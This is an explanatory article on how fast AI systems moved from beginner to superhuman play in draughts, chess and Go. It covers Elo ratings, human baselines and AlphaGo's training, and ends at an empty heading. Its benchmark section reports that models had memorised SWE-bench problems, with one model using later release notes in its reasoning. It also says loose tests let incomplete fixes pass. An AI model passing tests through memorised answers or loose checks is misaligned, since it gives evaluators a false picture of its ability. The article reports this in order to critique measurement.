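# How fast AI has moved through the human skill range in narrow domains

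## What the human range is and how a crossing is timed

Since the 1950s, programmers have had computers do tasks that people also do and that can be scored, starting with board games and later including photograph labelling, speech transcription, examinations and mathematics contests. On many of these tasks, the first machines performed like novices, later ones matched practised people, and eventually some did better than anyone alive. The human range for a task is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. A crossing is the passage of one AI system, or a series of successive systems, through that range. A system is superhuman at a task if it does better than the best human under the stated conditions, regardless of how it does on other tasks.

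People time these crossings mainly to learn how fast AI in general might pass human level. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, files its collection of crossing times, *Range of human performance*, under the heading "speed of AI transition". If machines pass through the range quickly in one skill after another, AI as a whole might go from the ability of an ordinary person to beyond that of the best experts in little time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that parity with the best human researchers in the coming years is fairly likely, based on how fast models caught up with experts on short science and coding tests. It grants that such tests consist of tidy, self-contained tasks with quick feedback. Judging that inference requires accurate crossing times, which several things can distort.

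### Four markers

A crossing time is the time between two events, so it depends on which two are chosen. Four markers are in common use. The first working system is the earliest program that does the whole task, however badly. The other three are human skill levels that a program can reach. A beginner has just learned the task, a typical skilled person practises regularly or does it for a living, and the best human is the strongest performer on record.

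The history of English draughts (checkers) shows how much the choice matters. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, the first program ran in 1951. Arthur Samuel of IBM showed a better one on television in February 1956, and Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team later solved the game, wrote that it easily beat novices. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as a former Connecticut champion. Nealey did not win that title until 1966, and his tournament results did not justify the billing, so he is a rough stand-in for the typical skilled person. The program Chinook never beat the world champion, Marion Tinsley, but it took the title in 1994 when he withdrew with cancer after six drawn games. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that perfect play from the opening position leads to a draw and found a strategy with which a machine never loses.

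| Start of the crossing | Years to Chinook's title (1994) | Years to the solution (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| First program, 1951 | 43 | 56 |
| Beginner level, about 1956 | 38 | 51 |
| Win over Nealey, 1962 | 32 | 45 |

AI Impacts dates the crossing from about 1956 to 1994, or roughly 38 years, but warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. If the endpoint is instead proof that no human could beat the machine, the crossing took 51 years. Both figures are defensible because they use different endpoints.

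Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable, because the start and end markers often differ without anyone pointing it out. The summary page of AI Impacts (2020) gives 3 years for image classification and more than 30 for Go. But the 3 years run from an untrained person to a trained one, while the 30 run from a beginner to superhuman play, so some of the difference arises because image classification was timed over a shorter range of skill. For chess alone, the end date is 1997 for those who count Deep Blue's match against Garry Kasparov and 2005 or 2006 for those who go by the ratings of later programs.

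### Elo ratings, and where their level comes from

Chess and Go have a finer scale than won and lost matches. An Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a number inferred from game results. The difference between two ratings predicts the expected score between the players, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

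E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games A should score about 91 points, perhaps from 91 wins and 9 losses or from 82 wins and 18 draws. A lead of 200 points gives an E of about 0.76, and a lead of 100 gives about 0.64. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds, E/(1 − E), by ten.

For chess, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at an Elo rating of 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest human rating on record, Magnus Carlsen's, at 2882. The Elo formula gives Carlsen odds of about 160,000 to one against the beginner. Nobody has played enough games between players that far apart to check those odds, and the two ratings are linked only through games among the many players in between.

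The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no predictions, and a rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it. In April 2018, for example, the American player Tatev Abrahamyan had a rating of 2366 with FIDE, the international federation, and 2473 with the United States federation. The beginner's 800 cannot be a FIDE rating under the current rules, approved in December 2023, which treat anyone below 1400 as unrated (FIDE, 2023). An earlier version set the floor at 1000. The familiar human range in chess therefore combines at least two scales.

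The problem is worse in pools made up only of machines. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated chess programs since the 1980s by playing them against one another. According to its explanatory notes, such games yield relative ratings that are valid only among those computers. To set the overall level, the association had computers play several hundred tournament games against people. The Chessprogramming wiki lists repeated cuts to correct the level, of 49 points and then 23 more in 1985, about 20 in 1986, and another 100 in August 2000.

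Shifts of this size can change the date of a crossing. AI Impacts dates the end of the chess crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on the Swedish list and Kasparov, the highest-rated human of the time, was rated 2851. That 51-point lead gives Rybka an expected score of about 57%. Another correction like the one in 2000 would have made Kasparov the favourite. The blog post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* also uses the Swedish list but picks Shredder 9 and the year 2005.

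Training by self-play also inflates a program's rating. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program trained this way. Its rating calculation includes the results of earlier matches against two human professionals, because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". This is probably because a program becomes especially good at beating its own earlier versions, while the formula counts those lopsided wins as strength against all opponents.

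Percentiles refer to people directly, but like ratings they depend on the pool of people used for comparison. In July 2015 FIDE's list had about 10,400 active players rated 2200 or higher, of whom about 2,200 were rated at least 2400. A program of strength 2400 would have been at the 79th percentile of that group, but above the 99th among everyone who knows the rules of chess. Comparing last year's program with masters and this year's with the general public can therefore show a large gain even if the program has not changed. Small pools also make percentiles unstable. CheXNet, a 2017 system for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, outscored three of the four radiologists it was compared with. That put it at the 75th percentile, but replacing one radiologist could have moved it to the 50th or the 100th.

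### The people on the other side of the comparison

Most tasks have no rating pool, so researchers need a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline, which is the score of a described group of people on the same test. A claim of human parity means that the machine's score equals the group's. Whether a machine reaches parity can therefore depend on who was in the group and what they had to work with.

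The human baseline depends partly on which tools people are allowed to use. A Microsoft system for medical diagnosis solved 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the physicians were generalists, that the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, and that the selected cases were extreme. The 20% is therefore a baseline for generalists working alone without a search engine, and specialists with their usual tools might have scored higher.

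Whether AI outperforms human experts can depend on the time limit, which headlines rarely mention. On RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, the best AI agents of the time scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

Good baselines are scarce partly because they are expensive. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, collected over 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The participants were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of them from leading universities. Still, 21 of the 169 tasks had no human attempts and rely on researchers' estimates. In the harder part of the collection, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. How researchers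 treat failed attempts affects their estimate of how long a task takes a human, and therefore the scale used to measure AI systems.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing machine-learning experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant experience. It paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field and gave them the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. Participants could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which is more demanding than using the average. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two attempts lies on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of twenty about 1.9 above it. A best-attempt baseline therefore rises with the number of people who attempt the task, and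 a machine can beat the average expert long before it beats the best of twenty.

Readers can correct for such choices only if developers disclose them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, lists what developers should publish: the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the resources they had, and any differences between the human and model tests. Developers must justify summarising the human scores by something other than the mean if the model's score uses a different measure. If they have no human baseline, they must explain why and offer another point of reference. Pay also belongs on the list, because an unpaid volunteer has less reason than a paid expert to persist with a tedious problem.

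### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates systems. The usable maximum is often below 100%. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, has a wrong official answer for about 6.5% of its questions, according to an audit that Margondai and colleagues cite, so a system that answered everything correctly would score around 93 or 94%. Leading models were already above 90% by early 2025. A saturated test may still show that a crossing took place, but it cannot show how far the machines went afterwards. Elo ratings do not saturate in this way, because stronger opponents keep appearing.

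Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The clearest documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects, each with automatic tests that a correct fix must pass. The benchmark also has flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. In 59.4% of them, engineers found flaws that made the problem extremely hard or impossible, such as a test that required a function name the problem never mentioned. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, which puts the highest score a model could legitimately reach near 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

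OpenAI then looked for signs that models had memorized the problems. It had one model question others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and every model could reproduce the original human fix, or word-for-word details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. One of OpenAI's models had solved 31 problems that the company judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. On one of them, its written reasoning used knowledge of the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

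Pass rates on the successor's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which would look like a very fast crossing. After a new audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of an 80% score come from broken ones, some of which had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass.

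Contamination and loose tests make a crossing look earlier than it was, while impossible tasks make it look later. Margondai and colleagues therefore give most weight to results that outsiders graded or audited, or that rest on problems new to everyone, such as those of a fresh mathematics olympiad. They find that when a crossing happens, AI has repeatedly taken one to two years to go from well below the expert baseline to matching or passing it.

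### Clocks and methods

A crossing can be measured in calendar time, training time or training compute. Calendar time is the interval between the dates when the field's successive systems reached two markers. Training time is how long a single system trains between them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, and the distance between two markers is how many times more operations the stronger system needed. These measures can give very different results. Programmers had worked on Go for decades, but AlphaGo Zero needed three days of training, according to DeepMind (2017), to go from random moves to beating the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

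A few methods account for most of the crossings. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure tunes on examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Search means working through possible continuations, such as moves and replies, before choosing one. Self-play trains a system by having it play against copies or earlier versions of itself.

AlphaGo Zero's network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. A search used those numbers to look ahead and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices and predict the games' actual winners more closely, which made the next round of search stronger.

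A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, then adapted to follow instructions and solve tasks. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, by trial and reward, to work through a problem at length before answering. The same reasoning model can often score higher with more test-time compute, the computation a trained system uses to answer one problem. A crossing date for a reasoning model therefore also needs a stated compute budget per question, much as a chess result needs a time control.

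## Chess: five decades from beginner to beyond the champions

In 1951, Alan Turing published the first program that could play a complete game of chess, and he worked out its moves himself with pencil and paper. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program was probably the first complete one to run on a computer. AI Impacts gives it an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level. That number comes from a chart in *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who named no source for it. A chart that L. Stephen Coles published in 2002 is no more reliable, since it shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, before any program could play a full game. Most estimates for the machines of the 1950s and 1960s fall between 800 and 1200.

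Better records start in the 1980s. By 1982, programs on small computers could evaluate up to 1,500 moves a second and beat most amateurs, according to Google Arts & Culture's *How AI is Shaping the Chess World*. The Swedish list begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, rated 1631.

In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won its opening game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. IBM upgraded the machine heavily, and it won 3½–2½ at normal tournament time limits in a rematch that ended on 11 May 1997. Nine years later Rybka reached a rating of 2902 on the Swedish list, higher than Kasparov's rating and higher than the human record that Magnus Carlsen set in 2014.

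### How the programs chose a move

From the 1950s to Deep Blue, chess programs worked in broadly the same way. A program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to some depth. A scoring function written by programmers then rated the position at the end of each line, mostly by counting pieces (a rook is worth about five pawns), with adjustments for things like the safety of the king. The program worked backwards from these scores, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

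Chess is hard to search because the number of positions grows quickly with depth. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead (two by each side) leads to 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, final positions, and looking six ahead leads to 1.8 billion. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of positions the program must score without changing the move it chooses. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level and now turns to move B. If the first reply it tries wins a rook for the opponent, B is already worse than A, and the program can skip every other reply to B. If the program always happens to try the best move first, it has to score only 2 × 35^(d/2) − 1 positions at an even depth d, which is 2,449 at depth four and about 86,000 at depth six.

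With good pruning, searching one half-move deeper takes about six times as much computing. Computers became faster by a roughly constant factor each year, so search depth grew by a roughly constant amount each year. If each extra half-move adds a similar number of rating points, the rating rises in a straight line over time. Deep Blue took this method furthest in its day, using hundreds of specialized chess chips to search about 200 million positions a second. Programmers also found better ways to prune the search and score positions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes only 30 to 50% of the gains to faster computers.

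### Forty years or forty-nine

Counting from 1957, chess AI took 40 years to cross the human skill range if the crossing ended with Deep Blue's match win in 1997, and 49 years if it ended with Rybka's rating in 2006. AI Impacts' page on crossing times uses 2006, because one match win does not show that Deep Blue had the higher rating, but its *Historic trends in chess AI* treats 1997 as the year chess AI became superhuman.

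Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to an Elo lead of about 58 points, but six games are a very small sample. If Kasparov had won the last game, he would have taken the match by the same score. The 2006 date rests on many more games, though nearly all of them were between machines. Deep Blue was also a one-off supercomputer, while Rybka ran on an ordinary PC, so part of the nine-year gap is the time home computers took to catch up. The earliest defensible date for machines passing the human champions is 1997, but 2006 is safer.

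### Did progress change speed at the top?

| Year | Program | Rating | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 | 47 |

Chess machines gained an average of (2902 − 800)/49, or about 43 rating points a year, on the way to the level of the best human. Over the next 14 years they gained (3558 − 2902)/14, or about 47 points a year. The average rate therefore changed little after they passed Kasparov's level.

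The match between the early rate of 43 points a year and the later rate of 47 is partly luck, because the early data are weak. If Bernstein's program really played at a 1200 level, the early rate drops to 35. On the Swedish list alone, the machines' progress slowed mildly, from 58 points a year before 2006 to 47 after. The association lowered that whole list by roughly 190 points over the years. If nobody revised the 1984 entry to match, the rate before 2006 was about 66 and the slowdown was larger.

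The rate after 2006 depends heavily on when the Swedish testers bought faster computers. In 2008 they moved some programs to much faster machines just as a new version of Rybka appeared, and the average program on the list gained 120 points. Without those points the rate would be about 38 a year. There is no good reason to remove them, since faster computers raised the earlier ratings too. AI Impacts counts that jump as worth four years of ordinary progress and found none worth ten or more between 1984 and 2018. None of these corrections suggests that progress sped up sharply or stalled at the level of the champions.

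The top of the human range was also rising a little. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record is higher than it would have been without chess programs, because the best players study with them.

### Beyond the champions

In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which applied to chess the self-play method of its Go program AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero was given the rules but no human games. After about four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors, it had passed Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Critics objected that Stockfish had to spend a fixed minute on every move. DeepMind then published a 1,000-game match under more normal conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, a lead of about 50 points. AlphaZero had gone from beginner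 to superhuman play within hours, while earlier chess programs had taken 49 years.

AlphaZero's lasting effect was on how chess programs score positions. A trained network does this better than hand-written rules, so a program needs to examine fewer positions. Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network in August 2020, a month after the 3558 rating on the Swedish list, so the yearly rates above don't include that gain. Stockfish still uses largely the same search algorithm as before, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), so ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) goes too far in calling AlphaZero the program on which all modern chess engines are based.

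Other systems dropped the search altogether. A network that DeepMind released in 2024 chooses its moves without looking ahead, yet it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, a free chess website. Programs that do search rely less on raw speed than they once did. Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second on the test computers of Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines. That is one four-hundredth of Deep Blue's speed.

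Ratings of today's engines vary from list to list. In April 2026, the main table of the Computer Chess Rating Lists, a volunteer project, put Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open program built on AlphaZero's design, at 3444. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) reported ratings of 4093 and 3829 for Stockfish 18 on the project's tables for two chess variants with shuffled starting positions. Pohl rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings no longer have any tie to human ones.

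Pohl's ratings measure recent progress well because every version runs on the same hardware. Stockfish 16, from June 2023, is rated 3811, a gain of 94 points in a little over three years, or about 30 a year from software alone.

Handicap games give a better sense of the gap between engines and humans. Gwern's *'AI chess' directory* lists a 2020 report that the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the engine Komodo 5–1 when Komodo played without one of its knights. Smerdon needed an advantage that would decide most games between club players.

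Most games between top engines now end in draws. *AI Rating List* (Schröder, 2025) reports a November 2025 match of 3,000 games in which Leela won 520, lost 354 and drew the remaining 71% with Stockfish. Testers start games from lopsided openings to get more decisive results, but 63% of Pohl's 39,000 games were still draws, with White winning 14,243 and Black 41. Two engines that drew every game would have equal ratings, however differently they understood chess. AI Impacts knows of no upper bound to chess performance, but if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect player could earn only a limited rating against opponents who seldom err. A slower rise in ratings could then mean that chess games have little room left to show differences between engines.

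Draughts was solved in 2007, and no later program can improve on that solution. AI Impacts (2020) counts over 30 years for AI to cross the human skill range in draughts, compared with around 50 in chess. Like the chess programs, the draughts program Chinook used look-ahead search and a hand-made scoring function, along with stored tables of solved endings. These methods got further sooner in draughts because it is a much smaller game.

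### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models were not built for chess and learned it from the text of books, websites and game records. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people played it against Stockfish for fun, and The Spectator's *LLM chess* recalls elementary blunders and illegal moves. An odd exception came in September 2023, when OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of around 1700 by predicting the next move in a game record. Willison (2024) suggests that the likely reason was its training data. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. Such data was evidently not enough on its own, though, since GPT-4 itself played very badly.

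The change came with reasoning models. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* has rated about 140 model versions by their games against one another and against a few fixed opponents. One of these opponents is a program that plays random moves and has a rating of 400 by convention.

| Model | Released | Rating | Games | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | 299 | −588 to −412 |
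| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | −82 to 95 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 83 | 33 to 262 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 27 | 1079 to 1589 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | November 2025 | 1963 | 51 | 1813 to 2112 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | February 2026 | 2178 | 18 | 1973 to 2384 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2243 | 13 | 2038 to 2449 |

Between December 2024 and November 2025, the best reasoning models rose from below the random mover to the level of a good club player on ChessBenchLLM. A model can rate below the random mover because it forfeits the game after two illegal tries at one move. The steepest rise between generations was Google's, from 345 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, to 1963 for Gemini 3 Pro five months later. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), Google's account, reports the same jump. ChessBenchLLM converts the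 newest rating of 2243 to about 2132 on the FIDE scale, just short of the professional level of 2200. Dedicated chess programs took from 1957 to 1984 to rise from 800 to 1631.

Other tests give much lower ratings for the same models. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2201 in one October 2026 paper, 1869 on a list cited in April by *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026), and 1149 on a third site, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). That last post is a weak source because it is a summary written by Claude, but it suggests that help with the rules explains part of the gap. When testers gave one Claude model a list of legal moves, the share of its moves that were legal rose from 8% to 73%. Ratings for OpenAI's o3 vary as widely. Chessdom (2025) gave its estimated human rating as 1686 after Google's August 2025 contest, while *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin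 and colleagues, 2025) measured about 758 with the model set to low effort. Test-time compute and help with the rules can therefore move a rating by several hundred points, many times what a chess engine gains in a year.

Some studies find no competence at chess. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, and none beat an engine set to the level of a human amateur. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but such papers go to review months earlier, so its results may already have been out of date given how fast ratings are rising.

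Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 new positions with one best move each. In December 2025 the best model solved under 40%, while five practised players, most with American ratings between 1700 and 2400, solved between 40% and 75% of samples of 20 that were slightly harder than the full set.

A language model plays chess far better when it is connected to a chess program. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a small language model to Leela's network so that it could use the network's internal representation of the board as it wrote. They then trained it in seven rounds on its own analysis, after a stronger program had filtered out the mistakes. The resulting model, Queen, explains its moves in words. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697 on the Lichess scale, where the median grandmaster has 2730. GPT-5.6 Sol scored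 2071 on the same test. Before the seven rounds, a version that received a plain list of the pieces instead of the chess network's representation was rated 514, compared with 1782 for the full version.

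## Go: decades of slow gains, then a jump between 2015 and 2017

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan.

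One amateur rank is worth about one handicap stone, which is roughly a free move for the weaker player. If a 3 dan amateur gives a 1 dan amateur two stones, each should win about half their games. Professional ranks are much closer together, and a 9 dan professional is at most two or three stones stronger than a 1 dan professional. The human range in Go spans nearly 40 stones, although ranks vary between countries and servers.

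### Why chess-style search failed

A Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead leads to about 3.9 billion final positions in Go and 1.5 million in chess. Even perfect alpha-beta pruning would leave about 125,000 positions to score in Go and 2,449 in chess.

Scoring positions was even harder. A chess program can get a reasonable score by counting pieces, but all Go stones are equal. Their value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture the group they belong to, which may become clear only dozens of moves later. Programmers spent decades writing expert knowledge into their programs, but the programs still handled the whole board badly, even though they handled many local situations well, and faster computers hardly helped.

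Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. A 1983 article put the best programs at 20 kyu, a novice's level, and in 2003 programs on one Go server still ranked between 20 and 15 kyu. The AI Impacts page *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates beginner level to before 1987. Because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings, that date rests on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go wiki, which are a weaker record than handicap games.

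| Year | Program | Opponent | Stones given to the program | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Go Intellect | Youth players | 15 | Lost all three games |
| 2010 | MogoTW | Catalin Taranu, 5 dan professional | 7 | Won |
| 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan professional | 5, then 4 | Won both games |
| 2013 | Crazy Stone | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan professional | 4 | Won |
| 2014 | Crazy Stone | Franz-Josef Dickhut, 6 dan amateur | None | Won the first game, lost the match |

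### Monte Carlo tree search

Most of the gain between the first two rows came from Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The program builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves already in the tree. At each point it picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus, which shrinks the more often the program has tried that move.
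2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there it plays the game to the end with quick, partly random moves for both sides and notes who won. This is called a playout.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move along the path.

Finally the program plays the move it has tried most often. The method needs no scoring function for unfinished positions, because a finished game is easy to score. One playout is poor evidence, but the program tries good moves more often, so the tree grows deepest along the most likely lines of play and the averages become more accurate.

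By 2009 such programs held low dan ranks on KGS, a popular Go server. Crazy Stone reached 5 dan there in January 2012 and 6 dan in March 2014. Before AlphaGo, top professionals could still give the best programs a three-stone handicap and win, according to *computer go*, a University of Alberta course page.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2 dan professional and the European champion, by five games to none. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo added two neural networks to the Monte Carlo tree search that earlier programs used.

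The policy network proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then had a copy play earlier versions of itself for a day, adjusting it to favour moves that led to wins. Without any search, this copy beat Pachi, the strongest open-source program, in 85% of games.

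The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised their outcomes, because successive positions differ by one stone and share the same winner. Its error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the improved policy network play itself and trained the value network on one position from each of 30 million games. The error on new games fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training games, so the network was no longer memorising outcomes.

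The search combines the two. At each point in the tree it chooses the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total trials) / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far (from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win), P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 trials. Move A has P = 0.4, Q = 0.10 and 80 trials, so it gets 0.10 + 0.4 × 10/81, or about 0.15. Move B has P = 0.1, Q = 0.05 and only 4 trials, and gets 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.25. The search tries B next, because it has barely examined it. On reaching a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a playout.

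DeepMind also measured what each part contributed. On a single machine, the policy network alone had a rating of 1517. With search added, the rating was 2177 when only the value network evaluated positions, 2416 when only playouts did, and 2890 when both did. Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, had a rating of 1929.

AlphaGo's five wins against Fan Hui overstate its strength a little, because Fan Hui won two of the five faster informal games they also played. AlphaGo's score over all ten games corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. DeepMind had trained this version's value network on fast games played by the full program, including its search, and had repeated the procedure several times.

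A later version, Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), Master was also the version that beat Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 in May.

### AlphaGo Zero's self-play loop

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Unlike Master, which was first trained on human games, it started from the rules and random moves. It uses one neural network instead of AlphaGo's two, and its search does not use playouts.

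In each round the best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 search trials per move, or about 0.4 seconds. For every position the program stores the share of trials that each move received (π) and the eventual winner (z, which is 1 or −1). Training then adjusts the network to make this quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large network weights

Here v is the network's prediction of the result and p is its move probabilities. The first term shrinks as the network predicts winners better, and the second shrinks as its probabilities get closer to the search's choices. By copying the search, the network learns to pick moves without searching that previously took 1,600 trials to find. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

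In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues showed games from several stages of training. After 3 hours the program chased captures much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours it handled the fundamentals of territory and of keeping groups alive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. If passing that version counts as passing the best human, the program went from beginner to past the best human in about 33 hours of training. Unlike people, who learn ladders (long chains of forced captures) in their first lessons, the program learned them late.

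DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did (54% against 49%), but the self-taught network beat it within the first day of training. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied the same self-play training loop to chess in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

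### Ratings and training times

| Version | Main result | Published rating | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3144 | About a month in three stages |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 3739 | Several months |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | 60–0 online, 3–0 against Ke Jie | 4858 | Not published |
| AlphaGo Zero, small network | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee | None in the final ranking | 3 days |
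| AlphaGo Zero, large network | 89–11 against Master | 5185 | 40 days |

The last match can be used to check the ratings. Under the Elo formula, a score of 89 out of 100 implies a gap of 400 × log₁₀(89/11), or about 363 points. The published gap is 327 points, which predicts 87 wins. The two figures agree well, considering that the ratings come from games at five seconds a move and the match gave each side two hours.

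The gap between the programs and human players is less certain. DeepMind anchored its rating scale to humans using Fan Hui's rating of 2908, his ten games against AlphaGo and Lee Sedol's five. Ratings above AlphaGo Lee's are based on games between programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength.

### Thirty years or two

Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, from before 1987 to 2017. Three wins over Ke Jie are too few to prove that AlphaGo was better than him, so Grace also uses the October match. In that match, AlphaGo Zero won 89% of its games against Master, the version that had beaten Ke Jie. If Ke Jie were as good as AlphaGo Zero, he could also have beaten Master in 89% of games, which is hard to believe when he had just lost to it 3–0.

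The other measurement starts in early 2015, when the best programs were strong amateurs, and ends with Ke Jie's defeat in May 2017. That crossing took about two years, but it covers only the top of the range, since the gap between a 6 dan amateur and the best professionals is about four stones out of nearly 40. The 30-year figure better measures how long machines took to get from novice to champion. People who watched professionals play, and judged programs by whether they could compete, saw the crossing take about two years.

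AlphaGo was still far ahead of the previous trend. The version that beat Fan Hui was rated about 1,215 points above Crazy Stone, a gap of a little over five amateur dan ranks at Silver and colleagues' figure of about 230 points per rank. Crazy Stone had needed 26 months to rise from 5 to 6 dan, and at that pace five ranks would have taken about eleven years. The best programs had climbed faster between 2009 and 2014, at roughly one rank a year, which would have made it about five years. Both estimates are crude, and part of the lead came from the far larger hardware AlphaGo used against Fan Hui. On a single machine it was about four ranks ahead, equivalent to four to nine years of progress at those rates. Experts' expectation that a win over a professional was at least a decade away was therefore reasonable given the recent trend.

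### After AlphaGo

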